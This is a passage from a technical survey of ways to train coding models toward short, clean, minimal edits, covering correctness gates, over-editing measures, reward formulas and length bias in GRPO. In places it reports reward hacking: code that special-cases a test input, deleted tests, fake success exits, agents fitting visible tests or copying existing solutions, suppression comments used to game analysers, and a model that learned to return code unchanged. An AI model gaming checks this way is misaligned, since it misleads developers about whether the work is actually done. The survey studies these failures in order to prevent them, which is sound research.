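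After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model solved 65.3% of MBPP, compared with 46.0% before. We can't tell how much of this large gain came from the linter penalties, because Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary whole-answer rewards for comparison. They list that comparison as future work. They also did not report how many linter findings the model's code had before or after training.

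They also say that the reward needs work to reduce length bias, which could be a serious problem for conciseness. Suppose each token without a fault gets a reward of 0.01. A clean program of 50 tokens would get 0.5, and an equally clean one of 200 tokens would get 2. Penalising only the tokens at fault, and giving the rest zero reward, would avoid this particular bias.

### What a gate cannot fix

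A correctness gate is only as good as its tests. The first section used a test that calls the even-numbers function on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and expects `[2, 4]`. If that is the only test, this program passes:

```python
def evens(numbers: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Return the even numbers in a list."""
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return [2, 4]
    return numbers
```

The special-cased code is short, annotated and simple, and could earn the full reward of 1.00 even with the gate. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists this kind of special-casing among the known ways to cheat, along with deleting tests and exiting early with a success signal. Training reinforces such tricks just as it reinforces real solutions. Kadam cites a study in which GPT-5, released in 2025, cheated on 76% of the tasks in a benchmark built to detect special-casing. The rate on ordinary tasks is presumably much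 lower.

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) looked for cheating in the training of a coding agent. In 30% of attempts, the agent fitted its solution too closely to the tests it could see. Those attempts passed the final tests 52% of the time, against an average of 60%, which suggests that checking code with different tests gives some protection. Attempts in which the agent found a copy of the existing solution passed 72% of the time.

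The Qwen team responded by filtering out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and by monitoring the agent during training. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Neither fix involved the quality score. A team that plans to reward style only when code passes its tests may gain more from improving those tests first.

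The gate also doesn't stop a model from gaming the analyser with a working program. Many tools skip a line with a special comment, such as `# type: ignore` for MyPy, and a model could learn to add these comments unless the training system disables them. It could also break a complicated function into arbitrary pieces to get under a complexity limit. Even without gaming, a revision that satisfies an analyser can be poor. In one study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

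More fundamentally, analysers mostly check code against fixed rules, and poorly designed code often breaks none of them. In the code-search task from the benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, an analyser could find nothing wrong with a first version that assumes Python everywhere. The weakness appears only when the task adds a second language, and the analyser has no information about that later requirement.

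Tools can detect some design faults earlier, but only if they check more than the new code. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) points out that a function can look perfect by itself and still duplicate one elsewhere in the project. Cosine therefore checks that each edit is correct, then grades it inside a reconstruction of the project. Its model started from Kimi K2.6, which scored around 20% on the Slop-Bench benchmark. Cosine's model scored 5.6 percentage points higher, a relative gain of about 28%. The announcement doesn't divide the gain by type of fault, so it could come mainly from simple faults such as unused imports.

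Researchers can check whether a model is exploiting a quality reward. Masud and colleagues want them to report how much their results depend on the reward weights, to remove each part of the reward in turn, and to watch for rewards that rise while accuracy does not. The last check would have caught the problem in OLMo. Kadam adds that the final measure of quality should differ from the one used in training, and finds that few studies both do this and make the quality reward depend on tests. Robeyns and Aitchison used independent human judges but did not make the quality reward depend on tests, and REAL did neither. Kadam's own training runs, which combined the two kinds of reward, appear in the later comparison with sampling.

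## Can a model be trained to change less code?

When an assistant fixes a bug in an existing file, a reviewer has to check the change as well as the finished code. An analyser that grades only the finished code doesn't distinguish a one-line change from a rewritten function, so several teams have made the size of the edit part of the reward. Their models learned to make smaller edits, usually without solving fewer tasks, although one model also learned to return code unchanged.

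### Two ways to measure over-editing

Reviewers have to understand every changed line and decide whether it is safe. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) cites research in which developers preferred smaller repairs and accepted them more often. Reviewers in that research objected more to irrelevant changes in large patches than to the size of the patches.

Over-editing means changing more of the existing code than the request requires. Suppose a file contains this function, which returns the odd numbers by mistake:

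```python
def evens(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            result.append(n)
    return result
```

The smallest repair changes the `1` to a `0`. An assistant might do that and also insert a check at the top of the function:

```python
    if not isinstance(numbers, list):
        return []
```

Both repairs pass a test that calls the function on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and expects `[2, 4]`. But the added check makes the new version return an empty list for a tuple such as `(1, 2, 3, 4)`, which the original loop accepted.

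One way to measure over-editing is to compare an edit with a known minimal repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use this formula:

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here $C$ is the body of the buggy function, $G$ the minimal repair and $M$ the model's version. The distance $d$ is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. The buggy body above has 24 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them, so its distance is 1/24, or 0.04. The assistant's version makes the same replacement and adds 12 tokens, so its distance is 13/36, or 0.36. The excess $E$ is 0.32.

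Another way to measure over-editing is to revert one block of changed lines at a time and rerun the tests, as Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) do in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*. If the tests fail, the block was needed. In the example, changing the `0` back to a `1` makes the test fail, but deleting the added check does not. One of the two blocks is needed, so the score is 0.5.

These methods give different results for rewrites. If the assistant had replaced the whole loop with a correct one-line list comprehension, reverting that single block would bring back the bug, so the removal method would count the entire rewrite as needed. The comparison would count most of it as excess.

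The comparison can be unfair to a good repair that differs from the reference. In a check of 100 working repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. The removal method depends on what the tests cover. When Goel and colleagues applied it to developers' own fixes for SWE-bench Verified, a third of the code blocks appeared unneeded, mostly because the tests did not cover what those blocks did.

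Excess distance tracks reviewers' preferences, at least for short functions. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs without saying which model wrote them. When most of the developers found the same repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess distance 95% of the time, but it added less cognitive complexity only 73% of the time. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers but didn't know the scores.

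### How much do models change?

Measuring excess fairly requires bugs whose smallest repair is known. Zhu and colleagues created such bugs by damaging working code. They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, each with a reference solution and tests, and made one or two small changes to each solution. A program made the changes from a fixed list, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one or reversing a sort. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The minimal repair is to undo the damage. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

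The models were told what a function should do and asked to fix it. In one case, a one-line correction was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve.

In a second run, the request ended with "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table gives the results for five models without extended reasoning.

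| Model | Fixed | Excess | Fixed, with the clause | Excess, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.07 | 93.2% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.11 | 87.0% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.13 | 88.0% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.30 | 83.5% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.33 | 78.2% | 0.29 |

In a function of this benchmark's average length (110 tokens), an excess of 0.30 means about 50 added tokens, and 0.07 means about nine. The repository study below includes some of the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

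Across all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.3 percentage points. Many models can evidently make smaller edits but don't by default. Extended reasoning had no consistent effect, and larger models did not reliably make smaller edits. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, for example, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

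Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 most over-edited repairs into overlapping groups by what the models had done. In 64% of them the model added defensive checks or fallbacks, and in 63% it solved the task in a different way instead of repairing the existing solution. In 35% it changed the function's output or side effects, and in 24% it added features such as extra plots. These additions give the reviewer of a repair more behaviour to check, even though many of them would be reasonable in a new program.

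### Four ways to train for smaller repairs

An instruction has to be repeated in every prompt, and some models largely ignore it. To see whether training could make the habit permanent, Zhu and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant and 4,141 damaged programs, and compared four methods:

- SFT trained the model to reproduce the known minimal repairs.
- Filtered SFT used the model's own answers. The model wrote eight repairs for each program, and the researchers kept up to three working ones with the smallest edits.
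- DPO used the same eight repairs and paired the working repair with the smallest edit against the one with the largest.
- Reinforcement learning sampled 16 repairs for each program and scored them with tests and edit distance.

The reward for reinforcement learning was

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - 1.0 \times E & \text{if the repair passes its tests}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails or cannot be parsed}\end{cases}$$

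The minimal repair of `evens` has no excess and scores 0.1. The version with the added check has an excess of 0.32, so it scores 0.1 − 0.32 = −0.22, slightly less than a repair that doesn't work. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a broken one. This rule is severe for a five-line function, where a single unnecessary check is enough to exceed 0.3, and a user would normally prefer a wordy repair that works to one that doesn't.

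The failure penalty does, however, discourage the model from returning the buggy function unchanged. That would be the smallest possible edit, but it fails the tests and gets −0.2, so it can't beat a compact working repair.

The researchers tested each model on the kinds of damage used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max` or replacing `break` with `continue`. They also checked general programming ability on LiveCodeBench, where the model had solved 32.6% of problems before this training.

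| Training | Familiar bugs fixed | Excess | New kinds of bug fixed | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered SFT | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The SFT model did extremely well on familiar bugs, but testing it only on those would be badly misleading. It had mainly learned to undo the particular kinds of damage in its training data, and it fixed fewer than half of the bugs of new kinds. Its excess on the new kinds is close to zero because the figure counts only the repairs that worked. It also lost almost half of its score on LiveCodeBench.

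Filtered SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all fixed about 78% of the new kinds of bug. Reinforcement learning made much smaller edits than the other two and was the only method that did not reduce general ability. It also had twice as many samples per program, but the extra samples don't explain its advantage. With eight samples, it fixed 76.3% of the new kinds of bug with an excess of 0.030.

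A separate experiment with one bug per program includes the untrained model, which the table omits. The untrained model fixed 74.5% of the bugs with an excess of 0.089, and after reinforcement learning it fixed 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. The model trained with DPO made even smaller edits, with an excess of 0.013, but fixed only 64.0% of the bugs.

The edit penalty was needed to keep the repairs small. When reinforcement learning rewarded only correctness, repairs for the new kinds of bug had an excess of 0.189, nearly four times as much as with the full reward. Adding a penalty for cognitive complexity to the full reward raised the excess to 0.151. Zhu and colleagues suspect that cognitive complexity is too coarse a measure for repairs of one or two tokens.

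The training also reduced edit size on real bugs in another language. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of Java faults, the trained 4-billion-parameter model changed 35 tokens on average, down from 52 before training, and fixed 7.0% of the bugs, down from 7.4%. The smaller edits are encouraging, but a model that fixes so few bugs provides little evidence about how a strong assistant would respond to the same training.

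*PAFT* (2026) describes a form of fine-tuning on example repairs that, unlike plain SFT, explicitly trains the model to preserve the tokens that a repair leaves alone. It fixed more bugs than standard SFT in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and reduced the edit distance by up to 33%. On Defects4J, a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model trained this way fixed only 10.1% of the bugs, so it was not dependable either. The poor result for SFT in Zhu and colleagues' experiment may therefore be due more to copying synthetic repairs than to learning from example answers in general.

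### When returning the code unchanged pays

A bug fix has an obvious minimum edit, but a request to change what a function does may need a substantial one. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests using functions from pull requests to Rust projects. Five models wrote their own working versions of each function as it stood before the pull request. Every model then made the requested change to every version.

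The four open-weight models among the five generally changed less code when editing their own than when editing another model's. This was true in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern. A team whose members use different assistants may therefore get somewhat larger edits, as each model adjusts the code to its usual style.

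The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B, which made the largest edits, using GRPO and 355 tasks on code written by a Qwen model. The reward multiplies a score for similarity by a score for working code:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h}\times\big(0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the code builds and 0 otherwise, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of tests for the new behaviour that pass. $D$ is the size of an edit, calculated as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). $D_m$ is the size of the model's edit and $D_h$ is the size of the developer's original edit, so the model can make a larger edit when the task needs one.

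A correct edit of the same size as the developer's gets a reward of 1/1.33, or 0.75. A correct edit with twice as many changed characters and lines gets about 0.43, because $D$ is roughly four times as large. Returning the function unchanged gets about 0.6 if it builds, since it has no similarity penalty and still passes all the old tests. The reward can therefore be higher for changing nothing than for a correct edit that is somewhat too long.

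After training, the model returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. All of these answers were wrong, because the researchers had removed every task in which the unchanged code passed all the tests. Zhong and colleagues think the model became more likely to leave the code alone when it couldn't make the change. The reward formula makes that a sensible strategy for a weak model. Cursor had a similar problem when Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

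Even so, the trained model completed more tasks in most cases. The table groups the tasks by the model that wrote the original code. On each task, an edit size of 0 is the smallest edit any tested model made, and 1 is the largest.

| Author of the code | Edit size before | Edit size after | All tests passed before | All tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 | 0.20 | 16.9% | 19.1% |
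| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.22 | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.24 | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 12.4% | 20.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B (its own code) | 0.47 | 0.21 | 24.1% | 20.3% |

The edits shrank by more than half, but partly because the model sometimes left the code unchanged or failed in other ways. On tasks that it completed both before and after training, edits to the other models' code shrank by roughly 25% to 40%, which is a better estimate of how much unnecessary editing the training removed. On its own code, the model completed three fewer tasks out of 79 after training, which could be chance.

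The trained model tended to succeed where the original had added unrequested code, such as a new type with invalid syntax, and to fail where a small change had to be made throughout the function. In one task it should have replaced an old error type with a new one, but it kept the old type. A half-finished rename is harder for a reviewer to notice than no change at all, although the Rust compiler will often catch it.

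A strict prompt to leave names, control flow and error handling unchanged wherever possible was less effective than this training. Edit size fell slightly for three of the five code authors and rose for the other two.

### What do agents add in a whole repository?

A coding agent in a real project can add whole files as well as extra lines. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all run through GitHub's command-line agent. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, and the other 932 came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

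On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had. But the ratio fell to 1.09 once the researchers left out test files. They classified all the extra edits, meaning blocks that the task's tests did not need plus every edit to a test file:

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |

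The rest were mostly comments and formatting. Many reviewers would welcome the tests. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. A reward that penalised the total size of a patch would discourage agents from adding such tests, so an edit penalty for agents should probably exclude test files.

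On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in models' patches were unneeded, compared with 14% in developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three Gemini Flash models left more. On DeepSWE, about 20% of the code blocks in agents' patches were unneeded, compared with 21% in developers' patches.

This favourable result depends on the tests. The researchers also had a language model write small scripts comparing the code's behaviour with and without each block. They then counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix, and the unneeded share fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. That check favours developers because it treats their patch as the standard. Current agents may over-edit slightly more or slightly less than developers, but the difference is much smaller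 than the raw line counts suggest.

Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers could check, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or swallowing an exception. The check added to `evens` also changes behaviour. More than a third of the unneeded blocks matched the behaviour of the developer's fix, so deleting everything that the tests don't require would also remove some correct code.

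Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily leave less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate was almost unrelated to its share of unneeded code. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (the correlation between success and the share of needed code was −0.59).

Instructions seem to work less well on patches than on short functions. Luo and colleagues compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that prompts asking for minimal patches hardly reduced their size. Goel and colleagues wrote prompts to discourage leftover edits but did not test whether they worked. They also asked models to justify each part of a finished patch and remove whatever they couldn't justify. About 66% of the code the models removed was unneeded, but they removed only 36% of all the unneeded code.

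### Trimming the patch afterwards

A team can also leave the model as it is and shorten each patch after the agent finishes. To do this, *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) groups the edits that the agent made between one test run and the next. It removes one group at a time, latest first, and keeps the removal if the tests still pass and the patch is shorter. It then does the same for all the edits to each file, and finally for single edits, until it can't remove anything more.

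On Linux kernel bugs, TRIM removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines, depending on the agent. With the best prompt the researchers tried, a model asked to shorten the patches instead removed 10.5% to 13.4%, and between a quarter and almost half of its attempts were invalid. On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM removed 20% of the changed lines in existing files, 327 of 330 fixes still worked, and 18 patches became identical to the developer's.

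Running the tests takes most of TRIM's time. For one of the agents, TRIM needed up to 16 test runs per kernel bug at about 30 minutes each, so a single patch could take eight hours. Most projects have much faster tests. A model trained to change less code doesn't need these extra runs after training.

Trimming can also remove needed code when the tests don't check enough. Goel and colleagues tried a similar method, using the agents' own tests and the projects' existing ones. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and only 89% of the patches still solved their tasks. That 89% includes many patches with a single block of code, which the method never removes. Among patches with several blocks, roughly one in four stopped working. TRIM broke about 3% of the patches it shortened. The studies used different models and removed pieces of different sizes,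 so the reason for this gap is unclear.

The two papers also disagree about where the unneeded code comes from. Mathai and colleagues attribute it to the agent's search for a fix, because nothing prompts the agent to remove ideas it has abandoned from the patch. Goel and colleagues traced only 4% of it to debugging steps and 83% to steps in which the agent was writing its intended fix. Part of the disagreement may be over labels, since an early fix that the agent later abandons could count as part of the search or as an intended fix. But if most of the unneeded code is part of the intended fix, training can help more than cleaning up after the search.

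Trimming has a more basic limit because it can only delete code. It could remove the added check from `evens`, but it could not replace a rewritten loop with the original loop with one number changed. Such rewrites appeared in 63% of the most over-edited repairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

Luo and colleagues combine the two approaches by training a separate small model to rewrite finished patches. Its training examples include developers' patches that another model had deliberately inflated, paired with the originals. Across four repair systems, the average patch originally made 242% more changes than the developer's, and rewriting reduced this excess to 4%. The systems still solved at least as many tasks as before. Prompts and other methods also shrank the patches, but lost between 49 and 217 solved tasks. SFT gave the model most of its ability to shorten patches but reduced their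 correctness, which DPO was needed to restore.

Nobody has compared training a model to make smaller edits with trimming unneeded code from its patches, using the same model and tasks. A team could use both methods. Goel and colleagues recommend trimming agents' successful attempts before using them for supervised fine-tuning. This would be safer than trimming a user's patch because the full task tests are available during training, but it would still delete any useful behaviour that those tests don't cover.

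## What is lost when training favours short, clean code?

Training for short, clean code can remove text that later readers need and make the code less likely to work. These losses are hard to avoid when training applies one measure of length to everything the model writes, because a developer may want a brief reply and readable code but still need the model to reason at length about a hard problem.

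### Where the goals conflict

Here are two ways to read a server's port number from its settings:

```python
def load_port(settings):
    return int(settings["port"])
```

```python
def load_port(settings: dict[str, str]) -> int:
    """Read the server's port number from its settings."""
    port = int(settings["port"])
    if not 1 <= port <= 65535:
        raise ValueError(f"port must be 1 to 65535, got {port}")
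    return port
```

Both versions pass a test that supplies `"8080"`. A penalty on line count would favour the first, since the second is three times as long. But the second version's type hints show what the function takes and returns, and its check catches a mistyped port before it causes a more confusing error elsewhere.

Short code can also be too dense. This version of the discount function from the section on measurement relies on Python treating `True` as 1:

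```python
def discount(member, weekday, senior):
    return 10 * member * (1 + weekday * (1 + senior))
```

It has two lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0, so it scores better than all three earlier versions on every measure in that section's table. But if the shop raises its top discount from 30% to 35%, a developer has to work out the formula before changing it, whereas in the other versions they only have to change one number. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to its current models, suggests telling the model not to treat fewer lines, shorter names or dense one-liners as substitutes for simplicity.

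Readers also need different amounts of help. A student who asks for the even-numbers function may not know that `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by 2, while an experienced developer would find that explanation tiresome. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four users who review the same program. After the first three users' requests have been met, the fourth still wants a formal description at the top.

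*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) found that extra safeguards can become over-engineering. The paper introduces Localized Preference Optimization, which applies a preference loss only to the tokens that differ between a secure program and an insecure one. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, but analysers found security problems in 37.4% of the programs that were meant to be secure. GPT-4o then revised these programs using the analysers' reports. One round cut the share with problems to 12.7%, and three rounds cut it to 9.4%.

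The extra rounds of hardening did not produce a better model. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 solved 38.9% of a version of HumanEval after training on code revised once, and 36.5% after training on code revised three times. On a security benchmark, 11.4% of its programs had a flaw after one round and 12.2% after three. These differences are small enough to be chance.

In the paper's example, a function runs a command that reports a file's type. After three rounds, the function puts quotation marks around the file name, runs the command through a safer interface and catches two kinds of exception. The safer interface fixes a real vulnerability. The quotation marks are unnecessary with that interface and break the function for any file name that contains a space, because the command then looks for a file with quotation marks in its name.

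### Why reinforcement learning can change length by itself

A training algorithm can favour some lengths even if nobody adds a length penalty. GRPO, as first published, averages over the tokens in each answer. Leaving out its clipping rule, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\,\big(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,n_i}\big)$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer.

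Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token in the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly, which favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, it favours shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets more encouragement.

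In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It divides every answer's sum by the same constant, such as the maximum allowed length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers gets a weight of −0.001, so tokens in the longer answer are no longer penalised less. Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

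Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the correction, Dr. GRPO, on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. They also found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. Cursor removed the length term when it trained Composer 2.

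Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a training step. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of a whole answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO. That fits the theory, but hard problems could also cause both long answers and errors.

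GRPO's division by length is probably not the only cause of longer answers. Its bias should make correct answers shorter, but *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that answers also kept getting longer during training on easy questions that a model had answered perfectly on its first attempt.

The reward itself may also depend on length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a learned score that favoured shorter answers, even among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong. A model's answers became 35% shorter when it was trained on this score, and 34% longer when the score was fully corrected for length. A reward can therefore change answer length considerably without anyone intending it, as happened with the mild preference for long answers among NVIDIA's annotators.

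Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where nearly all of an answer is reasoning. It doesn't show that GRPO makes programs longer.

### The lengths of reasoning, replies and code

A coding agent writes reasoning, messages to the user and code, and shortening one doesn't necessarily shorten the others. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) distinguishes training that shortens reasoning from training that reduces the tokens an agent uses over many turns. According to the paper, researchers have mostly tried the second kind on simpler tasks such as web search. Both kinds reduce computing costs, but neither directly rewards shorter code.

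Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code, but there is one documented way it can. During Composer 2's training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. A penalty on reasoning alone could make this worse, because the model could avoid it by moving more of its reasoning into the comments.

Anthropic measured a link between reply length and the quality of the work. In April 2026 it added an instruction to Claude Code that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had been investigating complaints about quality since early March, and it removed individual lines from the prompt to test their effect on a wider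 set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it four days after adding it.

This change was to a prompt, not to training, and it affected only one of the evaluations. But a reward for short replies could cause the same kind of harm if the model plans its next step in the text between tool calls.

A model can also write replies that are too long and code that is too short. When Cursor tested GPT-5 before its release, the model wrote long status updates and summaries, but its code was so terse that it was sometimes hard to read, with many single-letter variable names. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes how Cursor fixed both problems by setting the model's general verbosity to low and telling it to write readable code, with clear names and comments where needed. The messages became shorter and the code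 changes more readable. A single penalty on total tokens would also have shortened the messages, but it would have rewarded the single-letter names.

### What a length penalty can cost

Suppose a model can answer a request in two ways. A 60-line program passes its tests 90% of the time, and a 20-line program passes 75% of the time. The reward is 1 for passing, minus a penalty $c$ for each line:

| Penalty per line | Average reward, 60 lines | Average reward, 20 lines | Training favours |
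|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 | 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71 | The longer program |
| 0.005 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 | The shorter program |

The two programs score equally when $0.90 - 60c = 0.75 - 20c$, which gives $c = 0.00375$. If the penalty per line, $c$, is higher than that, training favours the shorter program, even though it fails two and a half times as often. A penalty of 0.005 is above this threshold, but that isn't obvious in advance, and the threshold differs for every request.

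A correctness gate doesn't remove the problem. If only passing programs pay the length penalty and failing ones get zero, the average rewards at a penalty of 0.005 are $0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.63$ for the longer program and $0.75 \times 0.90 = 0.675$ for the shorter one. The penalty above which the shorter program earns more rises only to about 0.0038. The gate prevents a broken short program from scoring higher than a working long one, but training favours the way of writing with the higher average reward, which can still be the shorter one.

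The missing lines may be the ones that handle unusual input, which would explain the lower pass rate. If the tests don't cover that input, the shorter program passes the same tests as the longer one, and any length penalty, however small, makes training favour it. A length penalty can even favour making no changes, as when the CROCODIL model returned a fifth of its functions unchanged.

Cursor used a nonlinear penalty for Composer 2, so that the model would finish easy requests quickly but could work longer on hard ones:

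$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the formula becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x}-1)$. The first 3 units of $x$ add 2 points to the penalty, as do the 21 units from 99 to 120. A little extra effort therefore adds much more to the penalty on a small task than on one that already needs hundreds of steps.

The penalty's input $x$ is a weighted combination of the number of tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, and the number of tool calls and turns. It mainly measures effort. If an agent writes its edits through tool calls, a shorter edit lowers the penalty, but so does skipping a test run or reading fewer files. The efficient behaviour that Cursor reports is making several tool calls at once, which saves time without affecting the code. A penalty like this needs separate rewards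 for coding style, which Composer 2 has.

### Ways to combine the goals

A weighted sum of correctness and style is easy to build, but its weights determine how much correctness can be lost in exchange for better style. For example, the localized preference method uses a loss that combines a preference for secure code with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest of the program. Removing the supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of StarCoder2's programs with a security flaw from 11.4% to 8.0%, but it also reduced the share of HumanEval problems the model solved from 38.9% to 27.4%.

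A team could instead set a threshold. In the example above, it could accept only ways of writing that pass at least 85% of the time, then prefer the shortest. That would select the 60-line program however highly the team valued brevity. The team could also set a threshold on length. A limit of 30 lines would select the shorter program even if the longer one always worked, and would reward the model for squeezing code onto fewer lines.

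In Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason to reject it. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the rubric items. This resembles how a reviewer decides, since tidiness can't make up for a serious fault, but small matters of style still count. Someone has to decide which faults are serious for each task, which helps explain why the tasks take so long to prepare.

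Another option is to rescale each reward before adding them up. GRPO normally adds them first and then rescales the total. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for working and another for being short enough, and the model is trained on two pairs of answers. The worse answer in each pair earns neither point. The better answer in the first pair works but is too long, while the better answer in the second works and is short enough. The better answers score 1 and 2, but rescaling within each pair gives both an advantage of +1, so the model gets no extra credit for being brief as well as correct.

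*GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward before adding them together, so the two better answers get +1 and +2. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 24,000 coding problems, with rewards for passing tests, for length and for running without errors. Their method had a similar pass rate to GRPO with the same three rewards, but produced markedly fewer overlong answers and fewer crashes. For a reasoning model, though, a length reward probably affects the reasoning more than the program.

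Annotators can also rate verbosity separately, as they did for NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset in 2023, where they also scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. A team can then check whether long answers are preferred because they are better or only because they are long, and choose how much length should count. But a single verbosity rating covers both the explanation and the code, so a coding assistant would need at least two ratings.

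Separate controls let the user make part of the choice. GPT-5 introduced a verbosity setting with three levels, which affects the length of the final answer but not of the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends the high setting for teaching, audits and handing work to someone else. Users can override the setting with written instructions for particular kinds of output, as Cursor did for code. To train a model to respond to such a control, a team could put the requested level in the prompt and reward answers that match it, so that short answers earn more only when someone has asked for them.

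### Does training for shorter code make it harder to read?

Few experiments on shorter code include human judgements of readability, but Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) included them in *ShortCoder*. They wrote ten rules for shortening Python, such as removing unneeded parentheses, replacing a loop with a list comprehension and using `elif` instead of nested conditions. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama assistant on 828 pairs of original and shortened programs.

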